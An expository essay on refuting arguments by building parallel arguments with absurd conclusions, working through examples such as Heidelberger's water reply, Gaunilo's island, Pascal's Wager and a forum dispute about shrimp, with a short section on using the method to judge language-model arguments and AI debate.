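# Testing an argument by building a parallel one with an absurd conclusion, and its use on AI reasoning

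## What it means to say that an argument proves too much

An argument "proves too much" when the same reasoning, applied to another subject, would lead to a plainly false conclusion. Critics usually make this objection by building a second argument that uses the same reasoning to reach an absurd conclusion. Philosophers often do this, as do people who have never studied logic.

For example, the American writer Norman Podhoretz argued that marijuana leads to heroin "in a substantial number of cases", since nearly all heroin addicts had begun by smoking marijuana. The philosopher Heidelberger replied that nearly all heroin addicts had begun by drinking water. Govier (1985) quotes both passages in *Logical Analogies* and numbers the steps of Podhoretz's argument. Replacing "marijuana" with "water" in those steps gives Heidelberger's argument.

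| Step | Podhoretz on marijuana | Heidelberger on water |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very few heroin addicts did not begin by smoking marijuana. | Very few heroin addicts did not begin by drinking water. |
| 2 (from 1) | So marijuana leads to heroin use in a substantial number of cases. | So water leads to heroin use in a substantial number of cases. |
| 3 (from 1) | The number of those cases is roughly the number of heroin addicts. | The number of those cases is roughly the number of heroin addicts. |
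| 4 (from 2 and 3) | So marijuana is a dangerous drug. | So water is a dangerous drug. |

Heidelberger changed only the substance and the way people take it. The parallel argument keeps the fact about addicts' pasts, the step from "came before heroin" to "led to heroin", and the further step to "dangerous". The first line is at least as true of water as of marijuana, so nobody can defend Podhoretz's argument by objecting that the evidence about water is weaker. The last line about water is false. Anyone who accepts the step from 1 to 2 in the left column must therefore give a reason for rejecting the same step in the right column.

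The argument in the left column doesn't compare people who smoked marijuana with people who didn't. In a hypothetical town of 100,000 people with 1,000 heroin addicts, 980 of whom smoked marijuana first, Podhoretz's first line would be true. But if 98,000 of the townspeople had smoked marijuana and 2,000 never had, then 980 of the smokers and 20 of the others became addicts, which is 1 percent of each group. Marijuana made no visible difference to anyone's chance of addiction, although nearly every addict had smoked it. Heidelberger's reply works without this arithmetic, because a reader who has never thought about comparison groups can still see that water does not cause addiction and that Podhoretz reasoned about marijuana in the same way.

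### The vocabulary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) defines an argument as a structure in which some parts, the premises, offer support to another part, the conclusion. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. "All birds can fly; penguins are birds; so penguins can fly" is valid, because anyone who grants both premises must grant the conclusion, but it is not sound, because the first premise is false.

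An argument's logical form is the pattern that remains when placeholders replace its subject matter. For example, "All poets are dreamers; all idealists are dreamers; so all poets are idealists" has the form "All A are B; all C are B; so all A are C." A listener who likes the conclusion may notice nothing wrong. But if A is cats, B is animals and C is dogs, both premises are true and the conclusion, that all cats are dogs, is false. The form therefore doesn't guarantee a true conclusion from true premises, and since the argument about poets depends on that form alone for its validity, it is invalid.

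In *Refutation by Parallel Argument*, Juthe (2008) calls the argument under attack the target argument (poets, marijuana) and the one that keeps its reasoning but changes its subject the parallel argument (cats, water). Govier calls the procedure "refutation by logical analogy", and the textbook author Edward Damer, whom Juthe quotes, calls it the "absurd example method". Strictly, "proving too much" is the fault in the target argument, though people also use the phrase for pointing out that fault.

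Podhoretz did not offer a valid argument and probably did not mean to. Govier takes the step from 1 to 2 as broadly inductive, because the causal claim either extrapolates from the correlation or proposes an explanation of it, and neither is guaranteed to be right. Govier reads the philosophers Judith Thomson and Maurice Finocchiaro as saying that Heidelberger's reply presupposes a deductive argument, one that aims at validity. Govier disagrees with them, because inferring causes from correlations raises general questions, just as deduction does, so if the inference plainly fails in one case, that casts doubt on it in another. That seems right. Podhoretz claimed only that the premise was good evidence, and the water argument is a reason to doubt even that.

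### Four moves that resemble it

Reductio ad absurdum refutes a claim by showing that something absurd or contradictory follows from the claim itself. Whately's *Elements of Rhetoric* (fifth edition, 1836) contains an example. If no testimony could ever establish a fact that disagrees with our experience, then an Eastern prince who had never seen ice judged wisely when he dismissed a traveller's account of it as a lie. But the prince was wrong, so the principle is false. Heidelberger's argument is slightly different, because its absurd conclusion, that water is dangerous, follows only from Podhoretz's way of arguing that marijuana is dangerous, not from the claim itself. The two methods are still closely related. If Podhoretz had stated a general rule, such as that whatever nearly every heroin addict did first is a cause of addiction, the example of water would have reduced that rule to absurdity.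 People seldom state their rules, and a critic can use a parallel argument without having one to refute.

A counterexample to a premise is a case that makes the premise false. Against Podhoretz, it would be a survey that found many heroin addicts who had never smoked marijuana. Heidelberger accepted the premise and challenged what Podhoretz inferred from it, so the lack of such a survey did not matter. Juthe adds that counterexamples do little harm to arguments that openly allow for exceptions. For example, a doctor might conclude that Jane has measles because she has red spots and a fever. The doctor already knows that some patients with these symptoms have something else, so finding one does not refute the argument. A parallel argument can still be effective here by showing that premises of this kind give too little support, or none. Juthe concedes that the two methods are easy to confuse.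 A critic can also use substitution to show that an argument form is invalid, as with the cats and dogs above, and many logicians would call that a counterexample too, though it targets the form rather than a premise.

A slippery-slope argument predicts that allowing one step will lead, through a chain of causes or precedents, to a bad end. Podhoretz's claim is partly a prediction of this kind, since it has marijuana users moving on to heroin. Heidelberger's reply doesn't predict that readers persuaded by Podhoretz would go on to outlaw water. The two columns of the table are connected by their shared reasoning, whether or not anyone ever moves from one conclusion to the other. Evidence that people stop halfway can therefore answer a slippery-slope argument but not a parallel one. Faced with a parallel argument, the defender has to find a difference between the two arguments, show that the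 second conclusion is not false after all, or give up the first argument.

The argument from analogy for a positive conclusion is the hardest of the four to distinguish from a refutation by parallel argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example that aliens who raised human beings as livestock would be doing wrong, and so, by analogy, are humans who raise other animals to eat. That argument compares two practices and concludes that one of them is wrong. A refutation by parallel argument instead compares two arguments, to show that because one fails to support its conclusion, the other does too.

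A single passage can contain both a refutation by parallel and a positive argument from analogy. Govier quotes the British doctor Penelope Leach, writing about group care for children under three. Defenders of such care point out that toddlers placed in it adapt and develop. Leach answers that a girl of thirteen who has to run the household after her mother's death will also adapt, and nobody concludes that the arrangement is good for her. This refutes the defenders' argument. Leach then adds that just as it is better for the girl to take on a household when she is grown, it is better for the toddler to learn social behaviour when mature enough to want to. This second claim is a positive analogy about how children should grow up, and it needs evidence about toddlers that the refutation did not supply. A reader could accept the refutation and still think group care harmless.

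### A refuted argument may have a true conclusion

Whately warned that people overrate refutation. An argument that has been satisfactorily answered "ought merely to go for nothing", and its conclusion may still be true on other grounds. When an argument fails, people nonetheless infer that its conclusion is false, as if no other argument could support it. Whately set out this invalid inference: if the argument is good, the assertion is true; the argument is not good; therefore the assertion is not true. He thought this mistake explains how a weak advocate can damage a sound cause.

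Juthe makes the same point with a dispute about ethics. Someone argues that there are probably no moral principles, because even rational people cannot agree on what they are. The reply is that people also disagree about the exact height of mountains, which is no reason to think that mountains have no height. If the reply works, disagreement alone is not a sufficient reason to deny that moral principles exist, but they still might not exist. In Juthe's words, the method refutes "an argumentation, not the believed thesis".

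Suppose the imaginary town still has 1,000 addicts, 980 of whom smoked marijuana first, but only 20,000 of its 100,000 people have ever smoked it. Addicts then make up 4.9 percent of the smokers and 0.025 percent of everyone else, a ratio of nearly 200 to 1. A defender of Podhoretz could build a better argument on those figures, and the water reply would not refute it, because practically everyone drinks water and there is no group of abstainers to compare. Such a gap would be evidence that marijuana was the cause, but not proof, since something else might lead people to both drugs. Heidelberger's reply refutes the argument that Podhoretz made, which contained no such figures, but it gives no reason to expect that nobody will find such evidence.

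### The phrase in the nineteenth century

In *On Proving Too Much*, Mizrahi found surprisingly little writing on the charge that an argument proves too much, and most of it was in nineteenth-century textbooks. The earliest account in the survey is Whately's, which Mizrahi quotes from a 1963 reprint but which was in print by 1836. Whately wrote that an argument proves too much when "it proves, besides the conclusion drawn, another, which is manifestly inadmissible". His example was the Scottish rhetorician George Campbell's argument that every correct syllogism is worthless because its premises assume what it sets out to prove. Whately answered that this objection, if it holds at all, applies to all reasoning, presumably including Campbell's own.

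In an American rhetoric manual of the 1850s, Coppée wrote that an argument may seem to prove its point and yet also prove an absurd one, "and thus the first conclusion is invalidated". His example was a reply to an argument against slavery. If "invalidated" means that the first conclusion is false, Coppée makes the overestimate that Whately warned about. In 1857, Gilbart described the fault as close to reductio ad absurdum but required only that the argument also prove points that neither party to the dispute accepts. Other people may not find those points absurd, so on Gilbart's version the force of the charge depends on who is arguing. Mizrahi considers all these accounts incomplete and separates three readings of the charge: the target argument has a false premise, has an invalid form, or gives its conclusion only inconclusive support.

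Whately also thought the method was popular because people untrained in logic can follow it. It is hard to explain to them why an argument is inconclusive, but they can see that it matches another argument in which true premises lead to an absurd conclusion. He thought the ridicule that often comes with the method had drawbacks as well as benefits, since some readers notice the joke and miss the reasoning in it.

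### Why it interests people who evaluate AI

A language model, a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue a passage, can write fluent arguments on almost any subject faster than a reader can check them. Human debaters have long exploited a similar gap. In Slate Star Codex's *Proving Too Much*, the blogger Scott Alexander observes that a debater needs only an argument that the opponent cannot refute in the time available. Alexander values the parallel argument because it is quick. If someone says that atheism is untenable because nobody can disprove the existence of God, one can reply that nobody can disprove the existence of Bigfoot either, without discussing the theory of proof. The same shortcut might help a person reading a language model's argument, or the judge in a debate, an oversight method in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before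 a judge who knows less than they do. Sometimes a reader can dismiss an argument simply because its conclusion is incredible. Whately noted that many people cannot find the flaw in the proof that Achilles never overtakes the tortoise, but are certain there is one because they know that Achilles would overtake it. However, he suspected that similar confidence had led many to deny Harvey's discovery that the blood circulates, and a judge who does not know the right answer lacks that certainty anyway. A parallel argument moves the question to a subject that the judge can assess without an expert, such as the effects of drinking water.

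## What a successful parallel shows about the original argument

A parallel argument with a false conclusion must contain a mistake, and the critic infers that the target argument contains the same one. Mizrahi distinguishes three readings of this inference, which differ in what the critic accepts. A critic who accepts the target's form must reject a premise, while one who accepts its premises must reject the form. The most cautious critic claims only that the premises don't conclusively support the conclusion.

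Mizrahi illustrates the charges of a false premise and an invalid form with an argument for the existence of God by the medieval theologian Anselm. By definition, God is the greatest conceivable being. It is greater to exist than not to exist, so if God did not exist, God would not be the greatest conceivable being. Therefore God exists. In his exchange with Anselm, *In Behalf of the Fool*, the monk Gaunilo answered for the unbeliever, the "fool" of the title, with a parallel argument about a lost island described as more excellent than every other land. If the island did not exist, any real land would be more excellent, so the island would not be the most excellent. Therefore the island exists. Gaunilo wrote that anyone who offered this as a proof must be joking, or else he would not know whether the speaker or a convinced listener was the greater fool.

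From here a critic of Anselm can reason in either of two ways.

| Granting that Anselm's argument is valid | Granting that Anselm's premises are true |
|---|---|
| Gaunilo's argument has the same form, so it is valid too. | Gaunilo's premises are then true too. |
| Its conclusion is false, because there is no such island. | Its conclusion is false, because there is no such island. |
| So one of Gaunilo's premises is false. | So Gaunilo's argument is invalid. |
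| So one of Anselm's premises is false. | So Anselm's argument, which has the same form, is invalid. |

The choice between the columns depends partly on how one words the argument, because the same mistake can be a bad premise on one wording and a bad inference on another. Mizrahi gives Anselm's argument the form "P; if not Q, then not P; so Q", which is valid, so the fault should lie in a premise. But "God is the greatest conceivable being" has two possible meanings. If it means that there is a being greater than any other we can conceive, it assumes what Anselm set out to prove. If it means that anything deserving the name "God" would have to be that great, it is true by definition, but the conclusion doesn't follow, since perhaps nothing deserves the name. Gaunilo's own complaint covers both versions. He wrote that the speaker should first show that the island's excellence is a real fact,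 and not merely something a listener understands. A critic doesn't always have to choose between the columns, because a parallel argument can, as Juthe points out, show that something is wrong without showing exactly what.

### Why the parallel needs equal support

Both columns contain a step that does not follow. For example, this argument is sound: all mammals breathe air, whales are mammals, so whales breathe air. Replacing whales with sharks keeps the form but makes the conclusion false. By the reasoning in the left column, the shark argument must have a false premise, so the whale argument must have one too. But the false premise is that sharks are mammals, which has no bearing on whales. By the reasoning in the right column, the premises about sharks must be true because the premises about whales are. The shark argument would then be invalid, and so would the whale argument, but both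 are valid.

The missing condition is that whatever supports the target's premises must support the parallel's premises just as well. The anatomical evidence that whales are mammals is not evidence that sharks are, so the shark argument gives no reason to doubt that whales breathe air. Heidelberger's water argument met the condition because his premise about addicts' pasts was at least as well supported as Podhoretz's.

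Suppose that the target is valid and that the grounds for its premises support the parallel's premises equally well. The parallel's conclusion is false, so one of its premises is false despite those grounds. The critic can then conclude that grounds of that kind do not guarantee the matching premise in the target, though that premise may still be true. In a raffle with a thousand tickets and one prize, the odds support "Ann's ticket will lose" and "Ben's ticket will lose" equally. If Ben wins, the claim about him is false but the claim about Ann is true. A defender would have to withdraw the claim that the odds proved Ann would lose, but not the claim that she would probably lose.

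If the premises of both arguments are equally well supported, anyone who accepts the target's premises on certain grounds must accept the parallel's too. If they reject the parallel's conclusion, they must then give up either the inference or those grounds. To show that the inference is at fault, a critic can choose a parallel whose premises everyone already knows to be true. Juthe reports an example from the philosopher Ted Sider, who was answering an argument that people have souls. The argument was that necessarily, if I continue to exist without any of my present physical matter, I have a soul; it is possible that I continue to exist in that way; so I have a soul. Sider's parallel was that necessarily, if someone is a bachelor, he is unmarried; it is possible that Bill Clinton is a bachelor; so Bill Clinton is unmarried. The premises are true, since Clinton could have stayed single, but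 the conclusion is false because he married. An argument that relies on this pattern alone is therefore invalid, whatever the evidence about souls.

Mizrahi's charge of inconclusive support needs more repair. In his version, the critic starts from the claim that the target gives non-conclusive reasons for its conclusion, infers that the parallel does so too, notes that the parallel's conclusion is implausible, and concludes that the target's reasons are inconclusive. This conclusion hardly adds to the starting claim. Showing that reasons are inconclusive also may not give grounds for doubting what they support. Suppose a reliable neighbour reports seeing a fox in the garden last night. The neighbour's honesty and eyesight would support a report of a tiger about equally, but most people would still disbelieve it. This shows that a neighbour's word is not conclusive, which nobody had claimed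 it was. It gives no reason to doubt the report of the fox, because foxes often visit gardens and the same amount of evidence is enough for a likelier event.

To weaken an argument of this kind further, the critic needs a parallel whose premises give no support at all to its conclusion. The water argument is such a parallel, because addicts would have drunk water first whether or not it led to heroin. The critic can then charge that the target's premises support its conclusion no better than the parallel's premises support theirs, which is a serious objection when the parallel's premises give little or no support.

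### Whether an island is enough like God

Anselm's defenders have mostly argued, as he did, that Gaunilo's premises have less support than Anselm's. Anselm promised that if anyone could apply his reasoning to anything except the being "than which a greater cannot be conceived", he would find Gaunilo's lost island and give it to them. He argued that such a being cannot be conceived as having a beginning, whereas anything conceivable that does not exist can be conceived as coming into existence, and islands can come into existence. Gaunilo had also described his island only as better than all other lands, so there could be a better one that nobody has found or imagined.

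The best-known modern reply comes from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, who argues that the qualities that make an island great, such as its number of palm trees, have "no intrinsic maximum" (quoted in Grim 1982, *In Behalf of 'In Behalf of the Fool'*). However many trees an island has, another could have twice as many, so a greatest possible island is as impossible as a greatest number. Knowledge does have a maximum, because a being that knows, for each proposition, whether it is true cannot know more. If Plantinga is right, the idea of Gaunilo's island is incoherent for a reason that need not apply to God, so the failure of the island argument is no evidence against Anselm's.

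Grim replies that greatness in islands is not a matter of size. Beyond some point, more palm trees would be a nuisance, so the best island has the right number of them, not the largest. *Ideally sized islands* (2017) similarly defines the ideal island as one whose good qualities stand in an ideal ratio. Grim also applies Plantinga's reasoning to God. If a ruler's power grows with the number of subjects, and there is no greatest possible number of subjects, then there is no greatest possible power. Grim does not think this is a good argument against God, but thinks it is as good as Plantinga's argument against the island. *Plantinga, Coherence, and Gaunilo's Lost Island in advance* likewise concludes that Gaunilo's idea of a perfect island is no less coherent than Anselm's idea of God, and that both need selective interpretation.

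Grim's most effective reply uses an island that need not be perfect. Modern versions of Anselm's argument define God as a being that must exist if it is possible, so their crucial premise is that God's existence is possible. Grim describes an island with 40,000 palm trees, each yielding 1,000 large coconuts a year, and also defines it as something that must exist if it is possible. Plantinga's objection does not apply, because nothing on this island has to be the greatest of its kind. Anyone who grants that the island is possible can prove by the same steps that it exists.

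As Grim acknowledges, a believer can consistently hold that God is possible and the island is not. He denies that the parodies show Anselm's argument to be invalid, since a valid argument has valid parodies, but he thinks they show that the premise about possibility assumes much more than it seems to. If we say that a unicorn is possible, we commit ourselves to very little, but if we say that one of these specially defined things is possible, we have already agreed that it exists. The premise therefore needs as much support as the conclusion, and the defender has to explain why it has more support for God than for the island. This result is weaker than a proof that one of Anselm's premises is false, but it is enough to stop the argument from serving as a proof.

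### An open question and a wager

Mizrahi's other two examples also depend on what supports the premises. In 1903, G. E. Moore argued against defining "good" as, say, "pleasant". Someone who understands both words can agree that a thing is pleasant and still wonder whether it is good, whereas nobody who understands "bachelor" can wonder whether a bachelor is unmarried. Moore concluded that goodness is not the same property as pleasantness, or as any other natural property. The parallel replaces goodness and pleasantness with water and H2O. Mizrahi takes its absurd conclusion to be that whether water is H2O is an open question. But in one sense that question was open for a long time. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Non-Naturalism* notes, most people who used the word "water" before modern chemistry did not know that water is H2O, and they were not confused about the word.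 It is absurd only to go on and infer that water and H2O are two different things.

Set out this way, the water argument has a true premise and a false conclusion, so the step between them must be faulty. An open question does not prove that two words pick out different properties, because the people asking it may not have discovered that they pick out the same one. One could also read Moore as claiming only that a real difference best explains why the question seems open. The parallel still matters on that reading, because ignorance explained the openness in the case of water. Moore's defenders need a reason to think that "good" does not work like "water", and his original argument did not give one. There may be such a reason, since philosophers still dispute whether moral words get their meaning the way names of substances do.

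The seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that it is rational to believe in God even if God's existence is uncertain, because believers gain an infinite reward if God exists. Let *p* be the probability that God exists and *f* the finite value of believing if God does not. The expected value of believing, the average of the outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is ∞ × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*). This is infinite for any *p* above zero, whereas not believing has a finite expected value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* quotes Diderot's reply of 1746: "An Imam could reason just as well this way". By the same calculation, we ought to believe in every god who might offer an infinite reward, including gods whose religions contradict each other.

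Some of Pascal's defenders answer that the rival gods are less probable, because no tradition supports them or because they are less simple than a perfect God. A difference in support defeated the parallel in the whale example, but it does not here, because a parallel's premises need only as much support as the original argument's reasoning uses. Pascal's calculation requires only a probability above zero, and even a one-in-a-million chance of an infinite reward has infinite expected value. The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed that when several options have infinite expected value, we should choose the most probable. According to the encyclopedia, this rule is not in Pascal's Wager. It might rescue a revised argument, but the need to add it suggests that Diderot was right about the original.

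Diderot's reply does not show where the Wager goes wrong. A natural diagnosis is that a premise is at fault because Pascal considered too few possible gods. The philosophers Antony Duff and Alan Hájek found another fault, in the inference. Suppose you toss a coin and agree to believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so the coin toss has the same expected value as believing outright. Pascal's premises, even if all true, therefore do not single out belief as the best choice.

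### Infinite shrimp and infinite electrons

Infinity causes similar trouble in a dispute on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning. *It's Better To Save Infinite Shrimp From Torture Than To Save One Person*, by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, gives several arguments for the claim in its title. One starts from the premise that it is better to spare an enormous finite number of shrimp from torture than to lengthen one person's life by a millisecond. Fifty years contain about 1.58 trillion milliseconds. On that premise, someone who faced the choice 1.58 trillion times should choose the shrimp each time, giving up fifty years of human life in total. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that sparing enough shrimp is better than saving a life.

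A commenter called Jiro replied that, by this reasoning, it is also better to save infinite electrons from torture than to save one person. The chance that electrons can suffer is tiny but not zero, so with infinitely many electrons the expected suffering would exceed any one person's.

Bentham's Bulldog was right to ask which of the post's arguments was the same as Jiro's. If we put electrons into the argument about milliseconds, its premise becomes that sparing a vast number of electrons from torture is worth more than a millisecond of life. Many readers would accept this about shrimp because they think shrimp may well feel pain, but hardly anyone would find it obvious about electrons, so the electron premise has less support. Jiro's reply works better against a simpler argument, that any chance of suffering, however small, outweighs a human life when multiplied by infinity. That argument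 requires only that shrimp have a nonzero chance of suffering, so it does extend to electrons. But it simplifies what Bentham's Bulldog wrote, and refuting it does not refute the argument about milliseconds.

*Arguments that arguments prove too much often prove too much*, a later post on the forum, raises two objections to Jiro's reply. One is that the electron argument has a flaw that the shrimp argument doesn't. We have no reason to think that any particular event would cause an electron pain rather than pleasure, so the two possibilities cancel out and there is nothing to prevent. Shrimp, however, have nervous systems, which give us some idea of what would hurt them. Jiro could answer that the word "torture" already stipulates pain. That would save the thought experiment, but only by assuming something nobody could find out about an electron.

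The other objection, a general one that gives the post its title, is that the charge of proving too much itself proves too much. Any valid form has many arguments with true conclusions and many with false ones, so if a single false conclusion could refute every argument of the same form, it would refute the good ones too. The post's example is an argument that it is better to save infinite humans from torture than to save one person. Few people would reject that conclusion, yet the argument has the same form as the one about electrons.

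This objection works against a critic who relies on form alone, but not against one who can also show that the two arguments are equally well supported. Form alone is not enough for the same reason that a parallel about sharks cannot refute an argument about whales. We know that humans suffer, so the argument about infinite humans does not need infinity to make up for doubt about whether they suffer. The electron example is a problem only for arguments that need infinity for this. The post also recommends that critics look for the false premise directly, which is better when they can find it, but a good parallel can give them a reason to start looking.

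One commenter on that post thought that most such disagreements are about the size of the numbers, which words like "infinite" and "nonzero" hide. Finite numbers separate the shrimp case from the electron case. Bentham's Bulldog estimated that 5,000 dollars can spare about 75 million shrimp from an agonising death. If, purely for illustration, the chance of being able to suffer is 1 in 10 for a shrimp and 1 in 10<sup>30</sup> for an electron, then 75 million shrimp include an expected 7.5 million that can suffer, while the expected number among 75 million electrons is practically zero. An argument from these figures would give a reason to help the shrimp and none to help the electrons, so Jiro's parallel would not work against it.

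### How much a faulty parallel should count

Equal support is often a matter of degree, and a calculation with invented numbers shows how much the degree matters. Imagine 1,000 pairs of arguments, each made up of a target and a parallel. In 300 pairs the two arguments share a fault. A parallel can also have a fault of its own, as the electron argument may, and the chance of this is *s*, whether or not there is a shared fault. Now a critic picks a pair at random and shows that the parallel is faulty. The chance that the target has the same fault is

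0.3 / (1 − 0.7(1 − *s*)).

The denominator is the chance that the parallel is faulty for any reason. It equals 1 − 0.7(1 − *s*), where 0.7 is the chance that the pair has no shared fault and 1 − *s* is the chance that the parallel has no fault of its own.

| Chance that the parallel has its own fault (*s*) | Faulty parallels in 1,000 pairs | Of these, pairs with a shared fault | Chance of a shared fault |
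|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 314 | 300 | 0.96 |
| 0.2 | 440 | 300 | 0.68 |
| 0.6 | 720 | 300 | 0.42 |

When *s* is 0.02, a faulty parallel comes close to refuting the target argument. The water argument is probably such a case, because its premise is so hard to dispute. When *s* is 0.6, the critic has raised the chance of a shared fault only from 0.30 to 0.42, and a defender who says "the fault is in your example" will be right more often than not. These figures exclude faults that only the target has, which a parallel cannot reveal.

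The result also depends on how much we trusted the target beforehand. Suppose experts have checked an argument so carefully that the chance of a shared fault starts at 0.05 instead of 0.3. With *s* at 0.2, finding that the parallel is faulty raises that chance to only about 0.21, so the fault is still more likely to lie in the parallel alone. With *s* at 0.02, the same finding raises it to about 0.72. A parallel can therefore overturn even a well-tested argument, but only if its own premises are almost beyond dispute.

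A critic who tries many parallels and reports only one can make the evidence look stronger than it is. Suppose the chance of a shared fault starts at 0.3 again, and the critic builds five parallels, each with an independent 0.2 chance of a fault of its own. Even without a shared fault, the chance that at least one of the five fails is 1 − 0.8<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.67. A reader who learns only that at least one failed should therefore put the chance of a shared fault at about 0.39, not the 0.68 that would be right if the critic had built only one parallel. A fault in the target would make all five fail, which the reader could check if the critic reported them all.

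## When two arguments count as the same argument

A parallel can expose a fault in the target only if the two arguments share their reasoning. Two arguments can share a logical form without sharing their reasoning, because every argument has several forms. For example, "All mammals breathe air; whales are mammals; so whales breathe air" has the valid form "All A are B; all C are A; so all C are B." If each letter stands for a whole sentence instead, the argument has the form "P; Q; so R". Finocchiaro points out in *Informal factors in the formal evaluation of arguments* that every argument with two premises and a conclusion has this form. "Paris is in France; cats are animals; so Moscow is in Spain" also has it, with true premises and a false conclusion, but nobody would take it to refute the argument about whales.

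*Can we have a Theory of Fallacies?* (Davies 2012) argues that sharing an invalid form with a bad argument isn't enough to make an argument bad. Every argument has the form "Something, therefore something", including "Paris is in France, therefore Moscow is in Spain", so by that standard every argument would be bad.

Using only the forms that logic textbooks recognise does not solve the problem, because an invalid form can have valid instances. Affirming the consequent, for example, is the invalid form "If P, then Q; Q; so P". Finocchiaro's example is that if Ronald Reagan lives in San Diego, he lives in California; he lives in California; so he lives in San Diego. But in 1967 the philosopher James Oliver found a valid argument of the same form: if something is red, everything is red; everything is red; so something is red. The conclusion follows from the second premise alone, as long as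 anything exists.

An argument can have an invalid form and still be formally valid, because it may also have a valid form. This is easy to overlook because logicians define an argument as formally valid if and only if it has a valid form, which seems to imply that an argument is formally invalid if and only if it has an invalid form. Finocchiaro answers that inference with a parallel argument. If a person is a doctor if and only if they have received a doctoral degree, then by the same reasoning a person is a non-doctor if and only if they have received a non-doctoral degree. That conclusion is false, since most doctors also have a bachelor's degree. A non-doctor is someone with no doctoral degree, and likewise a formally invalid argument is one with no valid form.

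### Whether form can show that an argument is invalid

Logicians can prove an argument valid by showing that it has one valid form, but they cannot prove it invalid by its form, because they would have to rule out every valid form it might have, and nobody has a complete list. Gerald Massey drew this contrast, now called the asymmetry thesis, in the 1970s. Oliver argued that the only rigorous way to prove an argument invalid is to show that its premises are true and its conclusion false.

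One of Massey's examples is "John took a walk by the river; so John took a walk." This is plainly valid, but logicians had no valid form for it until Donald Davidson proposed one in the 1960s. Davidson took the premise to mean that there was an event that was a walk by John and was by the river. Dropping the last part leaves the conclusion. A logician who had checked every form known a few years earlier and declared the argument invalid would have been wrong. Massey inferred that there can be no theory of fallacies. *A good argument that bad arguments are bad* (Botting, 2014) reconstructs his reasoning as assuming that such a theory would have to supply a formal method for showing that any invalid argument is invalid.

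Krabbe, in *Can we ever pin one down to a formal fallacy?*, replies that we can show an argument is invalid by imagining a situation in which its premises are true and its conclusion is false. He takes an example that Massey had discussed: if Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania, then Pittsburgh is not; Pittsburgh is not; so Harrisburg is. The premises and the conclusion are all true, so the facts alone do not show that the argument is invalid. But if Philadelphia were the capital, the premises would still be true and the conclusion would be false. This could not happen if the argument had a valid form, so we know that nobody will ever find one for it, even in a logic not yet invented.

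This defeats Massey's claim that only the actual facts can prove an argument invalid. But it works only where people agree about what is possible, as they do about state capitals but not about God or the most excellent island. It also does not defend parallel arguments, because Gaunilo and Heidelberger changed the argument and kept the facts, while Krabbe does the reverse.

Others reply that some forms do make arguments invalid. Bowles (1999), in *The Asymmetry Thesis and the Diversity of "Invalid" Argument-Forms*, cites Gary Iseminger's example "p or not-p; so q and not-q", whose premise is always true and whose conclusion is always false. Bowles adds more ordinary forms, such as "Few xs are ys; so this x is a y." An example is "Few logic papers are too long, so this logic paper is too long." This form makes the conclusion improbable given the premise, except in unusual cases, such as when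 the conclusion is a logical truth. Bowles does not know how many kinds of exception there are, so a reader still has to judge whether a particular argument is an ordinary case.

Thomas McKay proposed a rule that openly relies on such judgements. Under this rule, an argument is invalid if it has an invalid form that represents "all details likely to be relevant" to its validity. The form "P; Q; so R" leaves out the word "all", which the argument about whales depends on. Affirming the consequent leaves out the relation between "everything" and "something", which the argument about red things depends on. Finocchiaro accepts the rule and concludes that verdicts of invalidity are a matter of degree and open to revision. Botting objects that we can never be certain that a form includes every relevant detail, so Massey was right about proof. In practice the two positions are close, because Botting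 also holds that "this has an invalid form, so it is invalid" can be a good argument without being deductively valid.

Showing that an argument is valid takes judgement too. "Sam and Sue are doctors; so Sue is a doctor" is valid, because the premise means that Sam is a doctor and Sue is a doctor. "Tom and Dick weigh 200 kilograms; so Dick weighs 200 kilograms" has the same grammar, but the premise gives their combined weight. Only someone who understands the sentences can tell which form each argument has. Botting regards this as a problem of translation, which is solved once someone finds one correct translation with a valid form. Showing that an argument has no valid form is harder, because it means ruling out every such translation. But a critic can have good reason to believe that there is none without being able to prove it, just as a careful proofreader can have good reason to believe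 that a book has no misprints.

### The core of an argument

Govier gives judgement an even larger role. On her account, a critic who builds a parallel keeps the "core" of the target argument and varies the rest, and people recognise the core before they formalise anything. Her simplest example is this argument: Joe is sad; Peter is sad; so Joe is sad and Peter is sad. The parallel is: Reagan is aggressive; Thatcher is aggressive; so Reagan is aggressive and Thatcher is aggressive. A logician writes both as "P; Q; so P and Q", but can do so only after judging that it makes no difference who the people are or what they are like.

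Another of her pairs shows what can go wrong when we match arguments by their wording.

| Joe | Sherlock Holmes |
|---|---|
| Joe is famous. | Sherlock Holmes is fictional. |
| Anyone who is famous is rich. | Anyone who is fictional is real. |
| So Joe is rich. | So Sherlock Holmes is real. |

The sentences match word for word, but Govier thinks most philosophers would deny that the arguments share a form, because "fictional" and "real" do not describe a person in the way that "famous" and "rich" do. To call Holmes fictional is to say that there is no such person. One could instead say that the arguments share a valid form and that the one about Holmes has a false premise. The Holmes argument does not refute the one about Joe on either view. If the two do share a form, the equal support condition fails, because nothing that supports the premise about famous people supports the one about fictional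 people. A reader or a language model that compared only the wording would miss these differences.

Penelope Leach answers the defenders of group care for toddlers with a parallel argument about a girl of thirteen. Both arguments share a core, the step from "they adapt and develop" to "the arrangement is acceptable". Textbook notation reduces that step to "P; so Q", the form of any argument with one premise. This leaves out the general connection the step depends on, between adapting to an arrangement and the arrangement's being acceptable. The girl's case shows that this connection is unreliable. Govier concludes that a connection can be general without being formal.

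The critic has to decide what the core is, and may leave out something the arguer relied on but did not state. A defender of group care could object that the girl has lost her mother and the toddlers have not. That difference is important, but the argument from adaptation did not include it. If the defender adds it, the argument is better and Leach needs a new reply.

### Arguments that do not aim at validity

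General connections need not be formal, so parallels can also work against arguments that offer only some support for their conclusions, as Heidelberger's reply about water did. Another of Govier's examples comes from the philosopher Arthur Pap, who discussed the sentence "whatever is red is coloured" and expected the objection that it was too trivial to be worth discussing. Pap answered that the basic principles of logic are just as obvious, so by the same reasoning much of logic would be trivial. As Govier reads him, Pap denied that a trivial example is any reason to think the discussion trivial, so his reply applies even if the objector never claimed that one guarantees the other.

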